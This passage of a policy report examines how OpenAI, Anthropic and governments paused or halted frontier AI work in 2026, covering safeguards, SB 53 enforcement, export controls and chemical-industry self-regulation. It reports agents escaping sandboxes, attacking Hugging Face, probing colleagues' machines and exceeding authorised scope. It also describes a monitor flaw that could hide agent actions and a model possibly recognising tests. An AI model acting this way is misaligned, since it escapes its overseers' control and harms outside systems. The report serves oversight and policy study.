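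After stopping internal use, OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. OpenAI gave no counts, but said that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were low in severity. An outside reviewer might have rated one of those misses differently. In that case, a model connected to other machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees.

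OpenAI published this on July 20, the same day it discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The replay tested safeguards for staff using one model, so it was good evidence for resuming that use but showed little about the danger of cybersecurity evaluations, where the breach began. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

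OpenAI said only that the new requirements were in place for the large run it restarted on August 28. It reported that Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in tests modelled on the Hugging Face breach, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards. But the restarted run was training future versions of Astra, which might behave differently. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved one later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

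OpenAI ended its September pause on October 1, resuming RL training and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days run from September 20, when an agent in training escaped its sandbox and reached a public chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also mentions reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. The dates fit the sandbox escape better as the reason for the pause, though the other reports may have added to the pressure to stop.

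OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company used its strongest models as agents to attack its new defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these problems and had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

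This is better evidence than a list of new controls, because it comes from a serious attempt to break the defences, which could have found nothing and in fact found a good deal. The conclusion still does not rule out routes that take some skill to exploit, and OpenAI says its models are getting better at exploiting such routes. The agents may also have missed flaws that a later model would find.

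Anthropic resumed its own cybersecurity tests after building a classifier that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It let outside testers resume after they agreed to check their sandboxes before each test, state limits as instructions, and monitor the model live. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside systems.

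*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model may still have tried. It argues that even an unsuccessful attempt is a failure of alignment, so someone must investigate attempts as well as block them. Anthropic's alert to a person partly addresses this, but the company did not say how many attempts it had found. The commentary also says Anthropic's RL pause looked smaller than OpenAI's. This is hard to check because Anthropic did not say how much of its training used the higher-risk environments.

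### Did the frameworks work, or did incidents?

OpenAI's framework appears to have worked in August. Its tests found a possible danger before anyone had used Astra to cause harm, and the company announced restrictions the day after reaching that conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The finding was separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part.

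The two-week training pause fits this reading less well. On August 18, OpenAI cited both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. By September 1 it was describing the pause as a response to the breach, meant to harden its training systems, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also linked the pause to the breach. OpenAI has not given the dates of the pause. If it began within a day or two of July 20, when OpenAI identified its agents, it ended before August 7, so the Astra finding could not have caused it.

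Anthropic's halts are easier to classify because its framework has no threshold for hacking, so no result in a hacking test could have triggered a pause under it. Anthropic later wrote that its other tests, the audits before release, "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

OpenAI's comparison of Sol and Astra shows why capability thresholds would miss this kind of problem. Sol, which OpenAI had rated below the Critical level for hacking, often attacked systems it should have left alone, while Astra, which reached the Critical level, did not. Ranking the models by hacking skill alone would make Astra the more dangerous one. That is right if the concern is criminal use, but it may be wrong if the concern is what the model does unprompted. OpenAI ran these tests itself in simulated conditions, and Astra may just have been better at recognising a test, but the results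 are still a reason to have a separate trigger for what a model tends to do.

Incidents clearly triggered five of the eight halts in the table, and no published rule required any of the five. OpenAI and Anthropic could have fixed the immediate fault and carried on. They deserve some credit for stopping, but an outsider could not have predicted from their frameworks that they would stop, or for how long.

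This count somewhat understates the frameworks' effect, because a framework that prompts a company to prepare safeguards early may prevent the need for a halt. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High level for biology. It would probably have tightened security around Astra even without the breach. But it had already begun imposing stronger isolation because of Hugging Face, and it is much less clear that a test result alone would have led it to stop any training. Most likely, the breach made OpenAI willing to stop work and led it to adopt many of the controls, while the framework determined which model received the strictest ones.

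### Acting before a result is certain

OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities, which it confirmed 25 days later. This put the burden of proof on showing that Astra was safe.

OpenAI had used similar reasoning before. *OpenAI*, a brief for Bloomberg Government (Coulton, 2025), reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August, it extended the approach to stopping training, a more costly response than either earlier step.

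Testers can confirm that a model can break into hardened systems only by letting it try. A company that waits for the results before tightening its controls therefore runs the most dangerous tests under the weaker controls. For Astra, the evidence that settled the question included a full attack through a hardened browser and two previously unknown flaws that the model discovered and used during a benchmark. Tests of this sort led to the Hugging Face breach.

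The consequences of being wrong also differ. Suppose a delay costs C and running a Critical model under weak controls would cause harm worth H. If p is the probability that the model is Critical, stopping makes sense when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. To take an invented example, if the harm is 50 times the cost of the delay, a 2% chance is enough. Waiting until the model is more likely than not to be Critical would make sense only if the harm were less than twice the cost. The right standard therefore depends on the stakes, and companies may set it too high because they pay for the delay while other people would suffer much of the harm.

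But nobody can completely rule out a hidden ability, so the standard, taken literally, would stop every new model. A company that wanted to avoid that would have to decide informally when its doubts were small enough to ignore. OpenAI evidently did so for Sol, which it rated High and not Critical, but it didn't say in its August posts what result would have cleared Astra. A usable version of the standard would state in advance which tests a model must fail, and how hard the testers must try, before the company can treat the danger as ruled out.

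A company can also respond to doubt by removing the rule, as Anthropic did in February with one of its AI research thresholds. A precautionary standard therefore offers little protection if the procedure for changing it is lax.

The confirmed finding on Astra did not lead to a pause. OpenAI had restarted its largest run four days earlier, and it said in the post announcing the finding that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The framework allowed this because OpenAI had by then specified safeguards it considered adequate.

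OpenAI applied the same burden of proof to alarms during training. Under the rules it described on August 18, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On September 20, the run continued for about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert. If that alert was of the highest priority, OpenAI exceeded its limit by about five times, less than five weeks after publishing it. A precautionary rule like this needs a mechanism to carry it out and people who know they are supposed to act.

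### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders could check very little of this. OpenAI's post announcing its August pause already described the pause in the past tense. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the October 1 restart on October 23, so for about three weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements could have believed training was still on hold. No outside body appears to have confirmed that any of the training runs stopped, or that OpenAI had met its conditions before restarting them.

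Some of the evidence is public. The long-horizon model's unauthorised post appeared on GitHub, where other developers copied its method. OpenAI's agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's developers have published a record of the flaw and released a fix. This supports OpenAI's claim that it seriously tested its defences, but does not show whether they were good enough.

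The companies have responded mainly by letting evaluators in. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Altman promised evaluators access similar to employees', according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

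METR and Redwood Research had already tried such an arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that stayed on the premises. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with a user's full permissions.

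The pilot was a good argument for having evaluators inside the company, since outsiders would have struggled to find such flaws, but it was a much weaker check on the pauses. The researchers reviewed the monitoring system as it stood on or before July 21, not the expanded version that OpenAI relied on when it resumed training. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

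The public also got little information, and got it late. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on October 22. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what had been removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. Companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors.

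That worry justifies keeping code and security flaws private, but it is a poor reason to withhold the basic facts of a pause. An evaluator could confirm when a run stopped and restarted, and whether the company had met its stated conditions, without revealing how the model works. The October findings came from a pilot that predated Altman's promise, so they don't show whether OpenAI will allow such checks.

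### Safety cases as a condition for training

On September 28, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these should ideally amount to safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in ways that are hard to predict. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers justify building a model as well as releasing it.

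OpenAI's guidelines on training data, containment and monitoring call for manual checks of data, transcripts that agents can't alter, and repeated attempts to break into every service a model could touch. Under the guidelines, the software that assigns rewards should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring of that reasoning. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

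The proposal would also have several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes make it harder for a hurried majority to overrule one worried executive, though all of these executives work for the company that wants the model.

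A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This rule would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert.

A required safety case might not have helped either, since the September run already had one, and it relied on the false assumption that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Because the assumption was written down, OpenAI could see which part of its argument had failed. But preventing such a failure requires someone to challenge the assumptions before the run begins, preferably someone with no stake in starting on time.

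OpenAI restarted training three days after publishing the guidelines. Press reports of the restart describe security tests and repairs but don't mention a completed safety case. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, but it does not appear to have published one for any particular run. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether safety cases have ever delayed anything.

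Federal advice also leaves developers to decide when to resume. In voluntary practices published on October 16, three US agencies advise developers to check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. The agencies also recommend that outside auditors assess the controls. But a developer may start or resume training once its own senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, The Vanguard USA reports, and the auditors have no power under the practices to object.

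## Legal force behind company thresholds, and government power to stop a model

A company can ignore the federal practices of October 2026 without breaking any law, but SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. This gives company thresholds some legal force, though companies still choose them. Governments can also stop a model themselves, regardless of the company's framework. The United States used export controls to stop two Anthropic models in June 2026.

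### Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation

The idea of punishing firms for breaking rules they wrote themselves predates AI policy. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set it out as "enforced self-regulation" in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), building on a proposal Braithwaite had made a decade earlier. Under this scheme, the government sets an aim, and each firm drafts rules for reaching it that suit its own operations. A regulator approves the draft or sends it back as too lax. Once the rules are approved, breaking them is illegal. The firm's compliance staff enforce them, and if managers overrule the staff, this must be reported to the regulator.

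American coal mines are regulated roughly this way. Because rock differs from one mine to the next, each operator writes its own roof-support plan and submits it for federal approval. Inspectors can then penalise the operator for departing from it.

Braithwaite saw three weaknesses in the idea: regulators would have to read many private rulebooks, firms would write theirs to leave themselves leeway, and courts might be reluctant to punish violations of privately written rules. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so the reading would be manageable, but the drafting problem is much more serious.

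Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a related approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). The regulator requires a firm to study its own hazards and plan for them, rather than telling it which equipment to use or what result to achieve. For example, food safety rules require some processors to identify the points where contamination could enter, set a limit at each one (such as a minimum cooking temperature), and decide in advance what to do when a batch misses the limit. These limits and planned responses are similar to a capability threshold that specifies what a company will do when a model reaches it.

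Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach suited industries where firms differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure results. Frontier AI fits that description, because catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is poor evidence that anyone's precautions worked. But the approach also relies on firms having their own reasons to act on their plans. Food companies have such a reason, because they lose customers if their products make people ill. AI companies have less reason to pause, because they bear the cost of a pause that largely protects others, so a duty to plan is likely to be least effective for pause triggers.

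### What SB 53 makes binding

SB 53 borrows from both approaches. The California Legislature's text requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including how it defines its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and how it reviews those safeguards before release or extensive internal use. When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

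Regulators do not approve frameworks and cannot send them back, and the law requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" each topic. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analysed an earlier draft, acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for these plans. A framework could therefore satisfy the statute without calling for a halt at any level of capability.

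The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for these companies, since it is less than 0.2% of revenue for any company with annual revenue above $500 million, as they all have. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a late analysis from the California Legislature. The statute doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a company that used a model for a month without a promised safeguard might be fined for one violation or for thirty.

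### Writing weak rules, or changing them

The law allows companies to set weak thresholds and gives them a reason to do so. Suppose one company promises to halt training if a model completes any of five named attacks on a test network, while another promises "appropriate measures" if its leadership judges the risk significant. If both keep training a model that completes one of the attacks, only the first company has clearly broken the law.

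Publicity, by contrast, gives companies a reason to keep specific promises. Anyone can compare the frameworks, and a company that removes a promise will probably have to explain itself to journalists and its own staff. Yet eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise to pause. The timing fits the worry that legal liability discourages precise rules, but Anthropic gave other reasons, and there is no direct evidence that liability influenced the decision.

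A developer can also revise its rules at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to persuade anyone. On a plain reading, the 30 days begin when the company makes the change, so it could relax a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public weeks later. The attorney general might reply that the published text binds the company until it publishes another, and the statute doesn't settle this. Anthropic's policy is stricter than the law because it requires publication no later than the day a change takes effect.

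SB 53 therefore mainly prevents companies from quietly departing from their published frameworks. This is a modest but real gain, since before 2026 no specific statute applied to a company that broke its framework.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public test of the law came within six weeks of it taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI won't release a High model without safeguards.

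According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped some required safeguards. The group said the framework required special protection against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place before deployment.

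OpenAI said the rule did not apply because the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI therefore announced its reading of the rule at the same time as it relied on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

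Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to judge how autonomous the model was. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking ability and its autonomy in opposite ways. OpenAI's safety report says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for hacking, but took precautions because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI also couldn't measure autonomy definitively, but it treated the lack of a positive finding as enough reason to go without the safeguards. Applying the hacking standard to autonomy would have favoured the Midas Project.

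A court would also have to decide who benefits from unclear wording. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but read an ambiguous penal law in favour of the accused. A framework under SB 53 partly resembles both, since the company drafts it and the state punishes breaches. If courts read unclear frameworks in the developer's favour, developers would gain even more from vague drafting.

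The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have brought a public case over the model by the end of November. The complaint was credible, but no authority has publicly resolved it.

### Two frameworks at one company

In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address its legal duties. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that went beyond what the law required. Having two documents could make it harder to tell which promises California can enforce. A company could put its more demanding promises in one document and argue that only the other is its framework under SB 53. The attorney general might answer that both meet the statute's definition of a framework because both describe how the company manages catastrophic risk.

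Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* reported that the Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times in 2026. It said the May framework requires OpenAI to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The safety reports for GPT-5.6's preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

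OpenAI again said it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework instead. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the danger the year's incidents had made most pressing.

This complaint is easier to check than the February one because anyone can see whether a published report lists the tiers. Their absence doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to assign them internally. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, so omitting a tier for hacking or loss of control could be a breach even if OpenAI had assigned one.

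California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* doesn't cite SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

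The state probably chose the law it sued under for its remedies. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a developer breaks its framework or misleads the public about it. In this suit, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, so the state presumably did not choose the law for its penalties.

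### Auditors, verifiers and risk tiers

Illinois adds independent audits, which SB 53 lacks. An auditor with access to internal records could have settled much of the Codex dispute by checking which safeguards were in place and how OpenAI tested autonomy. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework has no grounds to object that the framework is weak.

California nearly adopted audits too. A July 2025 committee proposal would have required an outside auditor to check each year whether each developer was following its own rules, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

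Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's designation, but would first have had to notice that its standards had slipped.

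AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct, while SB 813 addresses the legal effect of a favourable verdict. California probably needs both kinds of rule if it wants verifiers that developers pay but can't easily pressure. Neither bill seems to have produced a working system, since the state's November proposals treat licensed evaluators as yet to be created.

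The EU Code of Practice sets stricter requirements for what a framework must contain. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk meets that standard. The company still chooses where each tier begins, but the European AI Office receives the framework and can question it. The sections on risk tiers and risk acceptance in OpenAI's May framework follow the Code's structure, so European rules may already be shaping documents that California can enforce.

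The White House accord of September 29 has no such legal support. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and creates no penalty. President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A company might still face a deception case if it falsely told the public it was keeping its promises, but it would probably face only criticism if it openly abandoned them.

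### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

None of these arrangements would let an official stop a model quickly, but the US government did so in June 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for broad use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners on June 9, and the government intervened three days later.

The South African news site TechCentral reports that researchers at Amazon got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then placed both models under export controls, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide overnight. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may explain why Anthropic did not just block users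 abroad.

Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, and showed that less capable rival models could do the same thing. If that is right, the shutdown did little to keep the ability from attackers. Access returned two weeks later, after a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules, protocol or playbook. The government had not published what level of ability or type of flaw would lead to a shutdown, or any test the models had to pass before access could return.

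Such an order is also hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. A company can apply for a licence, use the department's limited internal appeals or claim that the government violated the Constitution, but none of these is likely to restore a model within days. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that became inconvenient.

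The episode showed that the government could act fast, which matters if a released model is helping people attack hospitals or power grids. But export controls govern the movement of technology and access to it, so they are poorly suited to a model that escapes from its developer's test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face.

### Who else could stop a model

The shutdown came less than two weeks after the White House chose a voluntary system. The White House issued Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI, on June 1, the day before OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The order provides for a classified set of tests for judging advanced models. Because companies take part voluntarily, a bad score gives officials no new power to stop a model.

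The government has good reasons to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on published ones, and hostile governments could learn from them what worries American officials. But the trigger itself doesn't have to be secret. The government could classify the questions and still publish the level of ability that concerns it, who decides whether a model has reached that level, and what happens next.

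The EU has the clearest power now in force to stop a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Before acting, it can evaluate the model, including by demanding access to it, and discuss remedies with the provider. It can fine a provider that refuses. A provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can suspend it while they consider the case.

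The Act's grounds for action are broad, such as a serious concern about systemic risk, so a company can't tell from a test score whether the Commission will intervene. The power covers models that providers put on the European market. The Commission could use it to keep a dangerous American model out of Europe, but not to order a laboratory in San Francisco to stop training one.

US Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI shutdown bill in July. The Hungarian outlet Mandiner reports that it would require AI companies to report incidents and set up a formal response procedure, with steps ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Lieu called it awkward that the Commerce Department relied on an export law to hold back Anthropic's models. If the companies would write the procedure themselves, as Mandiner's wording suggests, the bill has the same weakness as SB 53 unless an official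 also approves it.

UK regulators cannot test a model before release or prevent its release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards, including the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment.

The House of Commons committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the ministers' decisions. The institute would not have to make the political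 decision about how much danger is tolerable, and it could keep working closely with companies without having to punish them.

The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the power to pause training would often have nothing in Britain to act on. A power to block release would matter more. The government has not adopted the plan. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposals for international guardrails, which include independent checks and quick incident reports. It says he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but it announces no power to stop a model.

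Courts offer another route. The California suit seeks a court order requiring changes at OpenAI, and a few days earlier Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further development. Litigation gives companies the fullest chance to respond, but it usually takes far longer than a training run.

| | Is a trigger published in advance? | Who can invoke it? | Can the company appeal? |
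|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, used on Fable 5 | No | Commerce Department | Limited; most decisions escape ordinary court review |
| Executive Order 14409 | No; the benchmark is classified | Nobody; participation is voluntary | There is no stop order to appeal |
| EU AI Act | Only in broad terms | European Commission | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| Lieu's bill (proposed) | A range of responses; no known threshold | Not clear | Not clear |
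| UK committee's plan (proposed) | Ministers would set the limits | A new regulator | Not settled |
| California's emergency power (proposed) | Evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control | State officials | Court review after the order takes effect |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | General law on nuisance and unfair business practices | The attorney general asks; a judge decides | Yes |

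None of the powers now in force has a measurable trigger. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because officials can't list every way a model might become dangerous. But a government could combine a few specific triggers, such as a confirmed escape onto the internet, with a broader emergency power that expires within days unless a court renews it. Companies could then prepare for the likely cases, and officials would have to justify using the emergency power in unusual ones.

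### Whether governments could judge a model

A government's power to stop a model is useful only if good evidence supports its decisions. The American testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Associated Press reports that the centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent head, so the head of its parent institute was running both.

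The centre has also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that its findings could be altered or buried for political reasons. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could be right. The danger of political interference is greatest when the government can also stop a model without a published trigger, because outsiders would then have no test result or rule to check the decision against.

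Even with more money, a testing centre would still have no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, gave the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. Testers who check only the booking would miss the mistake. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved harmful steps towards an ordinary goal, so the centre needs full records of what agents did.

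Qualified people are scarce too. One contributor to Ziosi and others' Carnegie report on California's law has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI. Officials who know the companies well may make better regulators, but a small state office will struggle to keep them if the companies also want to hire them.

Access to models is at least as large a problem as staffing. The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded than the American centre, but it also depends on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that such cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The European Commission's right to demand access is therefore a significant advantage, if it has enough experts to use it.

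California's attorney general has had to rely on subpoenas. According to his complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents. He says the company handed over a small amount of public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the attorney general's account is accurate, he knew roughly how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but not enough about most of the incidents to judge how dangerous they were.

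## Industries that policed themselves: chemicals and nuclear power

Government officials overseeing other industries have also had to deal with companies that knew far more than they did about the hazards. American chemical companies and nuclear utilities each responded to a disaster by setting up a scheme to police themselves. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, but researchers have tested the chemical one much more thoroughly.

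### What chemical companies promised after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies with no connection to the plant also suffered, because most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, according to industry polls. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

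Canada's chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created its own version in October 1989 and required every member to take part. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which set out more than 100 management practices for pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, the later handling of products, and relations with neighbours.

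The codes required companies to follow certain practices but did not specify the results they had to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste, but it set its own target, and King and Lenox note that using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

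Members could still put pressure on each other at the thousands of meetings the association held each year. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter from the US inquiry into the Deepwater Horizon disaster, cites an analysis that attributes the programme's success to such peer pressure, but the pollution data give little sign of that success.

### Did members pollute less?

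The American Chemistry Council says its members are four times safer than American manufacturing as a whole. This comparison can't show whether the programme works, because companies choose whether to join. The companies that join might be careful ones that would have done well anyway, or dirty ones that want to improve their reputation. The main studies differ mostly in how they deal with this selection problem.

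King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions data that facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each line of business and each year, they predicted a facility's emissions from its size, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

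King and Lenox found that members of the programme in 1990 tended to be bigger, better known and dirtier than other companies. After adjusting for these differences, they found that members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention towards companies that had not joined.

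Their adjustment covers only differences they could measure, so they ran a second model that compares each company with itself over time. This removes any lasting difference between companies, and the effect of membership was then no longer statistically significant. But the estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left, so the model could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

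Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Because companies chose whether to join the self-regulation programme, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. An earlier version of the paper gives an example. Suppose local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey makes joining more attractive to Dow. The whole company joins, including its plant in Louisiana, which faces no new pressure. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then changes compared with similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely reason.

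By this method, plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of reductions.

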